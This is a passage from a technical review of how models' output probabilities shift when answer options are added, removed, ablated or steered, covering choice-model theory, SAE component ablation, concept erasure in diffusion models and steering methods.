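| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | −0.01 | −0.43 |

Kev-4B follows Luce's rule almost exactly, as one would expect from its design. The Qwen model is more informative because it shows that a model can violate IIA badly without grouping synonyms. Its odds moved more than Jev's, yet on average the paraphrase took no more share from the original wording than from the right answer. But the Qwen model was right on only 55% of these texts when it had two options, so it may just have been bad at the task.

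Long lists cause large shifts too. When Rajput and colleagues padded the list to 64 options, Jev's typical shift was 0.83 with labels from unrelated fields and 0.60 with other labels from the same dataset. If similarity were responsible, the labels from the same dataset should have had the larger effect. The unrelated labels also lowered the right answer's log-odds by an average of 0.24. Adding as many as 128 unrelated questions to the same call changed almost nothing, so extra text alone wasn't the cause.

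The random labels in the first table control for list length and position. The average shift for labels similar to the wrong answer exceeds the average for random labels by about 0.07 when the added option comes last and 0.13 when it comes first.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option can avoid these shifts. The ratios between Jev's answers then barely changed when the list of options changed, but picking the option with the strongest "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose. The interaction between options that violates IIA may also let the model compare them.

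### Crowding and interaction

*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) separates two ways that adding near-duplicate options can lower the right answer's share. Each new option adds a term to the softmax total, so every old option loses share even if no logit changes, an effect the paper calls crowding. The new options can also change the old options' logits by interacting with them inside the network.

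In one example, a customer asks about the interest rate and annual fee on a credit card. Laya-421M, a small model that reads all the options together, gave 91% to the right answer, "card terms inquiry", and 3% to "ATM locator". Adding five paraphrases of the ATM option lowered the right answer to 17% and raised the original ATM option alone to 58%. Crowding can account for only a small part of this, because five exact copies with unchanged logits would have left the right answer at 79%, and none of them could have overtaken it.

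On 100 such questions, five paraphrases cut Laya's accuracy from 88% to 56%. Ahmmed and Tuhin compare this with Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, which they describe as scoring each option separately and therefore being affected only by crowding. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 57%. That is hard to reconcile with separate scoring, because a paraphrase could then be chosen only if its own score was higher than the right answer's. The prompt they reproduce for this model also lists all the options together and asks for a letter. Interaction between options probably contributed to the fall, so the comparison doesn't isolate crowding.

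### Predicting substitution from internal vectors

To correct for crowding, Ahmmed and Tuhin estimate how many near-duplicates each option has and reduce its logit accordingly. They take the vector that the network has computed for each option just before scoring it, and measure the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between each pair, counting similarities below a threshold as zero. The corrected logit is

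$$\tilde u_i=\frac{u_i}{\tau}-\log c_i,\qquad c_i=\sum_j S_{ij}^{\,p},$$

where the sum includes the option itself, with a similarity of one, and a larger exponent $p$ gives less weight to partial similarity. If an option has five exact copies, $c_i$ is 6 for each of the six, and together they get the share that one would have had. If the similarity is 0.93 and $p=2$, $c_i$ is about 5.3, and six equally good paraphrases count as 1.13 options.

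This is closely related to nested logit, which subtracts $(1-\lambda_m)\log n$ from the logit of each of $n$ equally good options in a nest. Subtracting the full $\log n$ corresponds to $\lambda_m = 0$, which treats the options as perfect substitutes. Here, the groups come from the network's vectors rather than from an analyst, and they can overlap. If Paris's vector were similar to both Lyon's and Berlin's, both cities would add to Paris's crowd, even if their own vectors were dissimilar.

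The similarities depend on the point from which the vectors are measured. In Laya's raw vectors, paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.98, but clearly different options had 0.80, so nearly everything looked like a duplicate. Subtracting the average vector of the options in the question worked even worse. Six of the nine options were versions of the same thing, so the average lay close to them, and subtracting it removed most of what they had in common, lowering their similarity to 0.19. Subtracting a fixed average computed from a separate set of questions gave 0.93 for paraphrases and 0.46 for different options, which a threshold of 0.50 can only just separate.

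The correction did not restore Laya's accuracy, which stayed at 56%. The right answer's average share rose only from 0.43 to 0.46, compared with 0.81 before the paraphrases were added. On 32 questions that Laya had originally answered correctly, a paraphrase now had a higher logit than the right answer, by 1.19 on average. The correction can lower a paraphrase's logit by up to $\log 6$, or 1.79, which would have been enough to reverse the order on 26 of these questions, but it reversed none. The interaction had changed the similarities used for the correction as well as the logits. The right answer's vector had become so similar to the others that its crowd size was 6.6, against 5.2 for the paraphrases, so the correction penalised it more than them.

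With five paraphrases in the list, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD's accuracy from 57% to 74%, and from 43% to 51% on questions from BANKING77. It lowered BANKING77 accuracy by three points when the list had no paraphrases. It didn't lower accuracy when Ahmmed and Tuhin replaced a wrong answer with several distinct, more specific ones. The correction didn't help on a harder set of mixed decisions, where the model's accuracy was only 27% before the correction. It also didn't help Jeva-4B, which encodes the options separately and then lets them interact. That model's accuracy stayed between 11% and 13% on two datasets.

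Similarity between internal vectors can therefore predict some substitution, but most of these results concern accuracy, which measures substitution only indirectly. A more direct test would compare every option's predicted and observed shares, including on lists where the similar options aren't paraphrases.

### Dominated portfolios and survey answers

In their portfolio study, Buchanan and Foster tested IIA by adding a third portfolio with a lower expected return and a higher risk than either of the original two. They corrected for option order. Their index is $2/(1+e^{|D|})$, where $D$ is the change in the log-odds between the original two portfolios, and it equals one when the odds stay the same. The average index ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o at 0.301 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.503. An index of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change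 in the odds, and 0.920 to a change of about 17%.

The ranking partly reflects how strongly each model's logits respond to any change. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one extra percentage point of expected return raises a portfolio's logit by 1.48 in Gemma 4 and by 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. If we divide each model's shift by its estimate, the effect of adding the useless third portfolio is equivalent to about 1.8 points of return for Gemma and 4.1 points for Llama. This is approximate because the published indices are averages, but it reverses the order of the two models.

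Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position makes the odds fragile, because models that strongly favoured one label when both portfolios were identical also tended to violate IIA. However, the correlation between the two indices is only about 0.24 across their twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, scored zero on the test with identical portfolios but 0.802 on IIA. The experiment also can't reveal groups, because the IIA index ignores the direction of the shift and the third portfolio was worse than both of the others.

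Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, describes a similar instability in work at Google in 2022 that used questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Asked how important family is, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing "not at all important" from the options might change these figures to 75% and 15%, even though the removed option had received very little probability. Johnson's figures are illustrative, and he doesn't say how often this happened.

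Most of the gain for "not very important" must have come from "very important", which lost nine points. The gain therefore can't be explained just by "not very important" being the closest answer to the one removed. Mixed logit can't produce such a loss when an option is removed, so the model must have computed different logits for the shorter list, perhaps because the remaining answers formed a different scale.

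### The order of the list and the mix of prompts

Reordering the same options can change a model's answer. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the order of the options in 1,700 exam questions. Jev 1.14, a later version of the model that Rajput and colleagues tested, changed its answer on 409 of them. Its score rose by only seven questions, because 113 right answers became wrong, 120 wrong answers became right and the other 176 changes were between wrong answers. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether individual choices are stable. An experimenter who removes an option should average over several orders before attributing a change to similarity.

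Pooling prompts can also create apparent groups. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied choices between answers written by different chatbots, some closely related. When language models judged three answers at a time, adding a near-copy of one chatbot took votes mainly from that chatbot. In the pooled choices, the log-odds between it and the third chatbot shifted by 0.10 in the third chatbot's favour. Within a single prompt, the shift was smaller and clear for only two of the four judges. Related chatbots tend to do well on the same prompts, so part of the pooled effect may come from averaging across prompts, as in the example with pets and transport.

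### Why changing the list is not an internal intervention

Deleting an option changes the text the model reads, so activations can change at every layer and every later position. The experimenter knows what changed in the prompt but not which internal change affected the odds. Jev's response to paraphrases is evidence that it treats two wordings as nearly interchangeable, but it doesn't show whether the wordings share a feature or the model represents them separately and detects the overlap when it compares them.

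An internal intervention would keep the prompt fixed and change a chosen part of the computation. Ahmmed and Tuhin come close to this with a second method, which blocks attention between different options in Laya. Attention is the step in which a transformer moves information between positions in the text. With five paraphrases on the list, accuracy rose from 56% to 74%, and the share going to the paraphrased option and its copies fell from 0.49 to 0.05. On lists without paraphrases, the method lowered accuracy from 88% to 78%. They avoided this loss by using the method only when the options' input text looked repetitive.

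The result can't be credited to the block alone, because they also trained about 330,000 new parameters, partly on lists with duplicates. The block is also incomplete. Options can't attend to one another, but the question's tokens can attend to every option and every option can attend to the question, so information can still pass between options in two steps.

A cleaner experiment would keep the weights and the list unchanged and block every route from the added option to the original two, including the route through the question. If the log-odds between the original two returned to their earlier value, the added option must have acted through those routes. Finding out what information those routes carried would require a further intervention on the features themselves.

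## Removing a concept and seeing what takes its place

Intervening on features can remove one reason for an answer at a time. "Beijing" fits a question about China's capital because it is in China and because it is a capital. Deng and colleagues removed the support for each reason separately.

### Finding features that work together

Deng and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital, currency and main language of ten countries. For each prompt, they took the five most active SAE features at every token and every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They dropped features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, because such features are hard to tie to one meaning. The remaining links joined the features into separate groups, which they call components.

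When they ablated a component, they replaced each layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, then measured how much the next-token distribution changed. Usually only two or three components had a large effect. The main China component was the same whether they started from the capital question or the currency question. They therefore represented each country by the features its components shared across the three questions, and each type of fact by the features common to all the countries.

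An SAE's reconstruction isn't exact, so using it could shift the shares even if every feature stayed on. Comparing each ablation with a run that used the unaltered reconstruction would separate the effect of the ablation from that of the reconstruction error.

When Deng and colleagues switched off one country's component and turned up another's on reworded prompts, the model gave the second country's answer 96% of the time. Changing the type of fact worked 93% of the time, and changing both worked 90% of the time. They chose the intervention strengths that gave the highest success rates, so these figures are somewhat inflated. Results for the larger Gemma 2 9B were similar, at 93%, 97% and 92%.

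### What replaced Beijing and Abuja

The table shows selected tokens from the questions about capitals. Deng and colleagues list only five tokens for each case, so "at most" marks a token they didn't list. The last column gives roughly the share each token would have had under proportional substitution, if only the correct answer's logit had fallen.

| Country in the prompt | Token | Before | Country component off | Capital component off | Proportional substitution |
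|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Peking | 0.35% | at most 5.0% | at most 2.7% | 11–12% |
| China | Shanghai | 0.23% | at most 5.0% | 5.0% | 7–8% |
| China | Madrid | at most 0.11% | 39% | at most 2.7% | under 4% |
| China | China | at most 0.11% | at most 5.0% | 6.7% | under 4% |
| Nigeria | Lagos | 11% | at most 4.9% | 17% | about 70% |
| Nigeria | Islamabad | at most 0.27% | 7.3% | at most 3.4% | under 2% |
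| Nigeria | Nigeria | 0.29% | at most 4.9% | 7.1% | about 2% |

With the China component off, Madrid came first, followed by Warsaw at 10%, Rome at 9.5%, Paris at 6.1% and Berlin at 5.0%. Under proportional substitution, Peking and Shanghai would have gained the most. The odds of Madrid against Peking rose at least 25-fold, so the ablation did much more than lower the logit of "Beijing".

With the capital component off, "the" came first at 12%, followed by "China", then "Beijing" at 6.4% and "Shanghai". Shanghai rose from 0.23% to 5.0%, slightly less than proportional substitution predicts, so the rise isn't evidence of grouping by itself. Shanghai's share relative to Peking's is more useful, rising from two thirds before the ablation to at least 1.8 times afterwards. This makes sense if the component had favoured names for the capital over names of other Chinese cities.

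The Nigeria results show the difference more clearly, because Lagos, the country's largest city, started with a substantial share, 11%. Turning off the Nigeria component reduced Lagos to at most 4.9%, even though Abuja lost nearly all of its 85%. Turning off the capital component raised Lagos to 17% and put it first. No fixed measure of how close Lagos is to Abuja can explain both the fall and the rise.

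The options that replace Beijing therefore depend on which attribute the experimenter removes. If we treated the options that gain the most share as members of Beijing's nest, the first ablation would put Beijing with Madrid and Warsaw, and the second would put it with Shanghai and the word "China", so no single set of nests fits both results.

A simple model with overlapping attributes explains much of the pattern. Suppose a token's logit gets 4 points for a link to China and 4 for being a capital. "Beijing" then scores 8, "Shanghai" and "Madrid" score 4 each, and an unrelated word scores 0, which gives Beijing 96% of the probability among these four. Removing the points for one attribute shifts probability to answers that share Beijing's other attribute. Beijing and Madrid have 49% each without the points for China, and Beijing and Shanghai have 49% each without the points for being a capital.

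The second prediction matches the near tie between Beijing and Shanghai, but the first fails because Madrid ended with more than seven times Beijing's share. Something other than being a capital must have favoured Madrid. With the same component off, the model's top currency was the euro and its top language was Spanish, so it may have defaulted to Spain once it lost the information about China. The language prompt had also given Spanish as the language of Peru, which could partly explain the Spanish answer. Madrid's lead doesn't mean the model treats Spain as the country most like China.

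The replacements for Abuja don't suggest that the model groups countries by region either. They were Islamabad, Kathmandu, Tehran, "Delhi" and "New" (presumably the start of "New Delhi"), and none is an African capital. These five tokens together had only 32% of the probability, so most of it went to tokens that Deng and colleagues don't list.

### Synonyms, translations and letters

"Beijing" started at 97%, which leaves little room to see what happens to near-synonyms, so the other questions give better examples. On the question about China's currency, "Yuan" had 80% and "Ren", the first token of "renminbi", had 14%. If only the logit of "Yuan" had collapsed, "Ren" would have risen to about 70%. Instead, with the China component off, "Ren" fell to at most 1.2%, while "Euro" rose to 64% and "Lira" to 20%. Similarly, "Chinese" fell from 37% to at most 2.7% along with "Mandarin". The near-synonyms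 fell together, as one would expect when an intervention removes a feature that supports them both.

Switching off the component for currencies had a much weaker effect, lowering "Yuan" from 80% to 59% and leaving "Ren" at 14%. The model evidently had other information about what kind of answer the question required.

The answers that replace the original one can also help identify what a component does. When Deng and colleagues asked for the first letter of "break", the model gave "B" a probability of 62%. With the first-letter component removed, the top answers were "K" at 30%, "E" at 14%, a lower-case "k" at 13% and "A" at 5.7%. The model was still answering with letters from the word, so the component seems to have carried the information that the letter should be the first one.

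Translation shows a similar split. Asked for the German word for "red", the model gave "Rot" 51%. With the German component turned off, it gave the English "red" 30%, the Spanish "rojo" 6.1% and the French "rouge" 3.7%. When the component for the word was removed instead, what remained was various German words and fragments.

### Components chosen by their effects

The finding that country components turn Beijing into other capitals is partly circular. Deng and colleagues tested candidate components and kept those that "yielded the most compositional changes", meaning components that changed the country but kept the type of fact, or the reverse. This rule would have excluded any component that replaced Beijing with a mixture of Shanghai and Madrid.

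The rule didn't guarantee some of the later results: a suitable component existed for every country, near-synonyms lost share together, and the components worked on reworded prompts. But the rule didn't work for translation or verbs, where Deng and colleagues had to combine several components to represent one word or one instruction. Clean separation between attributes may therefore be less common than the results for countries suggest.

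Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar pattern without choosing features in this way. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They traced which features contributed to the answer, then sorted them into groups and labelled the groups before suppressing each one. Suppressing the "Dallas" features led the model to give other state capitals, while suppressing the "say a capital" features led to answers that weren't capitals.

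This is better evidence that the replacement set depends on the attribute removed, but it is still one selected example. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also pushed features to negative values, a stronger intervention than setting them to zero. A fuller test would be to choose each country's component using only the question about capitals, then record which answers gain on the questions about currency and language. Ablating random components with equally large effects would provide a baseline.

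Deng and colleagues also tested whether switching off the components for one country and fact affected the model's answers about other countries and facts, which the shares for one question can't show. The model still answered all of these other questions correctly. So Madrid can replace Beijing when the China component is off without the model losing its ability to name the capital of Spain. Researchers who erase concepts from image generators usually measure this effect on other concepts, and they often find that the generator gets worse at producing related ones.

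### Erasing concepts from image generators

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a prompt. Developers erase concepts from such models to stop them from producing things like nudity or imitations of an artist. *SELECT* (2025) describes the usual approach as redirection, in which a prompt for the erased concept should produce what the original model would have produced for a chosen replacement, or anchor. A common objective is

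$$\min_{\theta'}\;\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\|^2+\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\|^2 .$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(c)$ is the noise that the original model predicts for prompt $c$, and $\theta'$ are the edited weights. The first term makes the erased concept $c_e$ behave like the anchor $c_t$, and the second keeps the output for a neutral prompt $c_n$ unchanged.

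With this objective, the experimenter chooses the replacement, so if they redirect "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel" and the edited model draws Clumber spaniels, that isn't evidence that the original model treated the two breeds as close. Damage to concepts outside the objective is more informative about which concepts the original model treated as close.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured this damage for 25 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used open model. The concepts came in five groups of five, covering dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one concept at a time, using an empty prompt as the anchor, and then asked for 500 images of each of the 25. An image counted as a success if a classifier listed the requested concept among its top five guesses. If $G_0(j)$ is the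 original success rate for concept $j$, and $G_i(j)$ is the rate after erasing concept $i$, each entry in their matrix is

$$\Delta(i,j)=G_0(j)-G_i(j).$$

When Bui and colleagues erased "English springer", its success rate fell to zero and the rates for the other four dogs dropped sharply, while the rates for most concepts in the other groups barely changed. Other erasures followed the same pattern, which they call locality. They also found asymmetry, meaning that erasing one concept could damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first.

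The model became worse at drawing two concepts, "bell cote" and "oboe", no matter which concept was erased, including Taylor Swift and Van Gogh. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the vulnerable concepts were "bell cote" and "projector". A large drop may therefore mean that the model already drew the concept unreliably. It is evidence that the concept is close to the erased one only if erasing other concepts does not affect it.

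Bui and colleagues chose the five groups themselves rather than deriving them from the matrix. For each group, they started with one concept, generated images of it with the original model, and picked four more concepts from those the classifier also detected in the images. "Clumber spaniel", for instance, was among the classifier's top ten predictions for 315 of the 500 images of English springers. Each group therefore contains concepts that look alike to the classifier, and a similar classifier then scored the results. The contrast between dogs and vehicles is still informative, but the matrix is weaker evidence about groups whose members don't look alike, such as tools used in the same job.

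Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used a larger set of 79 everyday objects. When they erased "cup" with each of four methods, the model's accuracy on cups fell from about 92% to between 8% and 10%. Its accuracy on "wine glass" also fell, from 91% to between 41% and 48%, although they had not targeted that concept.

In their wider tests, concepts lost more accuracy when their names had text embeddings closer to that of the erased concept. But the damage spread much further than the word "locality" suggests. Average accuracy on everything the model should have kept fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, depending on the method. The damage seems to decrease gradually with distance from the erased concept rather than stop at the boundary of a group.

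### Why the neighbours only lose

The entries in these matrices measure the model's ability to draw each concept, tested with separate prompts, so they don't have to add up to 100%. A model can succeed on every request for a cup and every request for a wine glass, so losing the ability to draw cups doesn't free up any share for wine glasses to gain. Most of the 25 concepts in Bui and colleagues' study also started near 100%, which left almost no room to improve. If the score for "wine glass" falls after "cup" is erased, that is evidence that drawing wine glasses depended on something the erasure damaged, but it doesn't show what the model now draws when asked for a cup.

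To find out what replaces an erased concept, one would ask the edited model for that concept and classify the results. Suppose that 500 requests for an English springer produce 300 Clumber spaniels, 100 other dogs and 100 images without a dog. These outcomes cover every image, so one could treat them as shares and calculate how the English springer's lost share divides among them. One would also have to subtract the mistakes that the original model made.

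Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, come close to this by tracking what the model draws for a concept as the erasure gets stronger. Gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the concept less likely, often converged on one consistent replacement. So did the task vector method, which trains the model to produce the concept more often and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Two versions of another method, ESD, produced more varied images.

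Lu and colleagues suggest that the first two methods damage the concept itself, so the prompt still steers the model towards it but the model produces something nearby. ESD leaves more of the concept intact and steers the model away from it, towards what it would generate without a prompt. If they are right, a consistent replacement under gradient ascent could be evidence that the model represents the two concepts as close, while the varied images under ESD would mostly reflect how that method works. They acknowledge that steering a model away from a concept can sometimes give consistent replacements too.

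The methods with the most consistent replacements also did more damage to unrelated concepts. Accuracy on those concepts was 52% after gradient ascent and 60% after the task vector method, compared with 70% to 75% for the two versions of ESD and for UCE, which edits the weights using a formula.

Replacement can also happen inside the network if training continues. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*) deleted neurons tied to place names from small language models and then retrained the models. The concept returned in neurons that had previously responded to similar concepts.

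When Saha and colleagues erased an object from image generators, an attribute requested only for that object often moved to a second object in the prompt. For example, after they erased benches, a request for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. The second object had the attribute in 35% of images before the erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards. The attribute may have moved because its original object was gone, so this isn't evidence that benches and birds are similar.

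### Whether asymmetry rules out categories

If a cup is in the same category as a wine glass, then the wine glass is in the same category as the cup. Damage can still be asymmetric, because the size of an effect depends on more than similarity. Asymmetric damage is therefore not enough to show that a model has no categories.

Diversion ratios are asymmetric even when there are no groups. If cat and dog have shares of 0.40 and 0.30, proportional substitution sends 50% of cat's lost share to dog, but 57% of dog's lost share to cat. The difference comes entirely from their starting shares.

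In an erasure matrix, some concepts may be fragile and some erasures may be especially disruptive. Suppose the damage has the form

$$\Delta(i,j)=a_i\,b_j\,s_{ij},\qquad s_{ij}=s_{ji},$$

where $a_i$ is how disruptive it is to erase $i$, $b_j$ is how fragile $j$ is, and $s_{ij}$ is their similarity. If oboes are three times as fragile as saxophones and both erasures are equally disruptive, erasing the saxophone hurts the oboe three times as much as the reverse. Their similarity is still symmetric.

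This explanation can be tested with three concepts. If it is right, then

$$\Delta(i,j)\,\Delta(j,k)\,\Delta(k,i)=\Delta(j,i)\,\Delta(k,j)\,\Delta(i,k),$$

because each side contains the same disruptiveness, fragility and similarity terms. An example that fails the test is a cycle in which erasing the first concept damages the second, erasing the second damages the third, and erasing the third damages the first, with little damage in the other direction. No symmetric similarity could produce that, however fragile the concepts were. Scores close to 0% or 100% would distort the test, since a concept can't fall below zero.

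Shared features can also produce asymmetry. Suppose drawing an oboe depends on two features, and drawing a saxophone depends on those two and two others. Erasing the saxophone removes everything the oboe needs, while erasing the oboe removes only half of what the saxophone needs. These results still pass the test, because the number of shared features is the same in both directions and the oboe is more fragile only because it has fewer features.

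Deng and colleagues' components show a similar imbalance. Ablating components for verb tasks cut accuracy on country facts to 73%, but ablating those for country facts left accuracy on verbs at 100%. The imbalance probably arose because the verb components were less specific, since ablating them also damaged translation and other verb questions. It does not have to mean that country facts depend on verbs but not the reverse.

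Broad concepts that include narrower ones, as "vehicle" includes "car", are a harder case. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", requests for particular vehicles still succeeded in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. Erasing the broad category for kitchen objects had a larger effect, reducing success rates from 95% to between 59% and 66%. The model may represent cars without relying on a general concept of vehicles. Alternatively, the methods may have changed the response to a particular wording and left most of the concept in place, since erasing "bird" also failed to stop the model from drawing a red bird, which can hardly be a separate concept. In that case, these results reveal little about how the model organises broad and narrow concepts.

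Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase Edvard Munch, but not the reverse. Someone who wants to remove one painter's influence might want this asymmetry, which a symmetric grouping of styles can't express.

### The choice of method

The same model can give different results depending on how the experimenter erases the concept. For two of the studies, the table compares accuracy on concepts that the model should have kept.

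| Method | Bui and colleagues, five concepts erased together | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98% | 92% |
| UCE | 50% | 67% |
| ESD | 56% | 54% |
| MACE | 73% | 55% |

UCE was the worst of the three in one study and the best in the other. This may be partly because the studies erased different numbers of concepts at once. When Bui and colleagues erased all 25 of their concepts together, UCE's accuracy on 75 others fell to 0.1%, while ESD's was 72%. The test prompts also differed, since Saha and colleagues also asked for objects with particular sizes, colours and materials.

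MACE, which combines separate small edits for each concept, has a similar limit. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) reports that MACE's accuracy on related objects fell from 93% to 80% when the number of erased objects rose from 10 to 20. Erasing celebrities also damaged its ability to draw objects. When many concepts are erased together, damage to an apparently unrelated one may come from the accumulated edits. Erasing one concept at a time is therefore better for estimating groups, though it takes longer.

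The results also depend on the anchor. Bui and colleagues erased the same concept with seven different anchors. Redirecting it to a synonym hardly affected other concepts, but it also did the least to remove the concept itself. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage to neighbours as an empty prompt. A closely related anchor, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer", preserved the other concepts best. Redirecting to the general word "dog" still damaged the other breeds. The damage stayed local with every anchor, but the amount done to each neighbour varied.

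Some newer methods, such as the one in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), try to preserve adjacent categories while suppressing the target. If such a method works perfectly, erasing "cup" will leave "wine glass" untouched even if the original model computes both with many of the same features. An experimenter looking for groups should therefore avoid these methods and compare several others to see which neighbours the model gets worse at each time.

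## Steering a concept and tracking the others

A researcher can steer a model towards or away from a concept by any amount and record every option's share on the same prompt. This seems well suited to finding groups, such as the words that gain share together when the model is steered towards animals. Which words gain depends on the model's categories, but also on the steering strength and how the steering vector was built.

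### How shares change as steering gets stronger

Taimeskhanov and colleagues study a simplified model in which every token belongs to exactly one concept and every context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after contexts from its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is the average activation over contexts from the target concept minus the average over other contexts.

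Let $M_j$ be the average log-probability of token $j$ after the target contexts minus its average after the others. Steering with strength $\alpha$ then adds $\alpha M_j$ to the token's logit, apart from a constant that cancels, so its share becomes

$$s_j(\alpha)=\frac{s_j(0)\,e^{\alpha M_j}}{\sum_k s_k(0)\,e^{\alpha M_k}} .$$

As in the earlier derivation for a push on the final activation, a token gains share as long as its $M_j$ is above the share-weighted average. Steering moves share towards tokens with high $M_j$, which raises that average. A token starts to lose share once the average passes its $M_j$, and this eventually happens to every token except those with the highest value. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise to a single peak and then fall. Tokens with the highest value only rise, and those with the lowest only fall.

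Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, because their $M_j$ is zero or negative while a target token's is positive. Some peak at a negative strength, so they fall as soon as steering towards the target begins.

In the invented example below, a steering vector for animals adds 3, 2, 0 and −1 to the logits of cat, dog, piano and car for each unit of strength.

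| Strength | Cat | Dog | Piano | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 20% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 27% | 22% | 46% |
| 2 | 44% | 53% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

An experimenter who tried only a strength of 0.5 would see piano gain share along with the two animals and might put all three in one group. At a strength of 5, dog has less share than it started with, so it seems to belong with piano and car. Only the result at a strength of 2 suggests the right grouping, and the experimenter couldn't tell from that row that it is the one to trust. The log-odds are more reliable here because they rise at a constant rate, by 2 per unit of strength for dog against piano and by 1 for cat against dog.

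Adding up shares over a concept also hides what happens within it. The target concept's total share always rises, along an S-shaped curve, even while most of its tokens lose share. A concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest tokens eventually loses all its share in either steering direction.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, the largest with several billion parameters, and on 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. They plotted the tokens that became most likely at a very high strength. Most of these tokens rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. This is good evidence for the shape of the curves, but mainly for words related to the concept, since those are the words that become most likely at high strength. With steering at the final layer, the tokens that became most likely were those with the most extreme $M_j$,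 but this generally did not hold at intermediate layers.

Very strong steering also hides the effect of the prompt. Transformers rescale the final activation before computing logits, so a large enough steering vector dominates the result. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach the inner products of the rescaled steering vector with the output vectors, whatever the prompt. When they steered strongly towards depression, for example, likely tokens included "sadness" and "despair". This is evidence about which output vectors point the same way as the steering vector, but not about how the model handles any particular prompt.

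Weak steering also does less damage. In the simplified model, the loss in prediction accuracy grows with the square of the strength near zero, while the log-odds shifts grow in proportion to it, so halving the strength halves the shifts but cuts the damage to a quarter. Since logits can be measured precisely, an experimenter studying groups can often use a strength too low to change the text the model writes.

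### Moving share from "father" to "mother"

Even at a well-chosen strength, the usual steering method can raise the probability of words unrelated to the concept. Park and colleagues compare this method with the ideal intervention for "He is my", which moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged.

A linear probe is a vector $\beta$ whose inner product with the activation predicts whether the next word will be male or female. The usual way to steer the model is to add a multiple of $\beta$ to the activation. Suppose "father", "mother" and "friend" have output vectors $(-1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $\beta$ is $(1,0)$. Adding $\beta$ lowers the logit of "father", raises the logit of "mother" and doesn't change the logit of "friend".

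| | Father | Mother | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Halfway, adding the probe | 24% | 24% | 52% |
| Halfway, ideal intervention | 40.5% | 40.5% | 19% |
| After steering, either method | 1% | 80% | 19% |

"Friend" gains 33 points halfway through the steering from "father" to "mother", mostly because "father" has already lost most of its support and "mother" hasn't yet gained enough to replace it. Someone who looked only at the halfway point might conclude that the model treats "friend" as more female than "father", which is true in the sense that "friend" is neutral but doesn't explain most of the gain.

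Dual steering, the method that Park and colleagues propose, adds the probe to the share-weighted mean output vector, $\bar\gamma$, instead of to the activation:

$$\bar\gamma_t=\bar\gamma_0+t\beta .$$

In the example, this mean has two entries. The first is the share of "mother" minus that of "father", and the second is the share of "friend". Moving the mean along $\beta$ changes only the first entry, so the share of "friend" stays at 19%. To keep it there, the method has to lower the logit of "friend" by about 1.5 on the way to the halfway point and then raise it again.

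Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with a given value on the probe, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution is closest to the original, if a closest one exists. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution to the new one. If the concept affects only how share is divided within pairs such as "father" and "mother", that activation also changes everything else as little as possible.

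In practice, the method takes many small steps. Each step $\Delta\lambda$ solves

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,\Delta\lambda=\varepsilon\beta,$$

where the left-hand side contains the covariance of the output vectors, weighted by the current shares. If nearly all the probability is on a few male words, the covariance contains almost no variation between male and female, and the equation may have no solution. Park and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The first steps then spread the probability over more words until the female ones have enough share for the method to work.

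They tested both methods on Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to captions. The concepts for Gemma included changing a verb to its third-person form and translating an English word into French. One prompt to Gemma ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe moved much of the probability through unrelated tokens such as "to", while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When they steered MetaCLIP-2 from cats to dogs by adding the probe, a picture of a cat and a dog together ranked first at some intermediate steering strengths.

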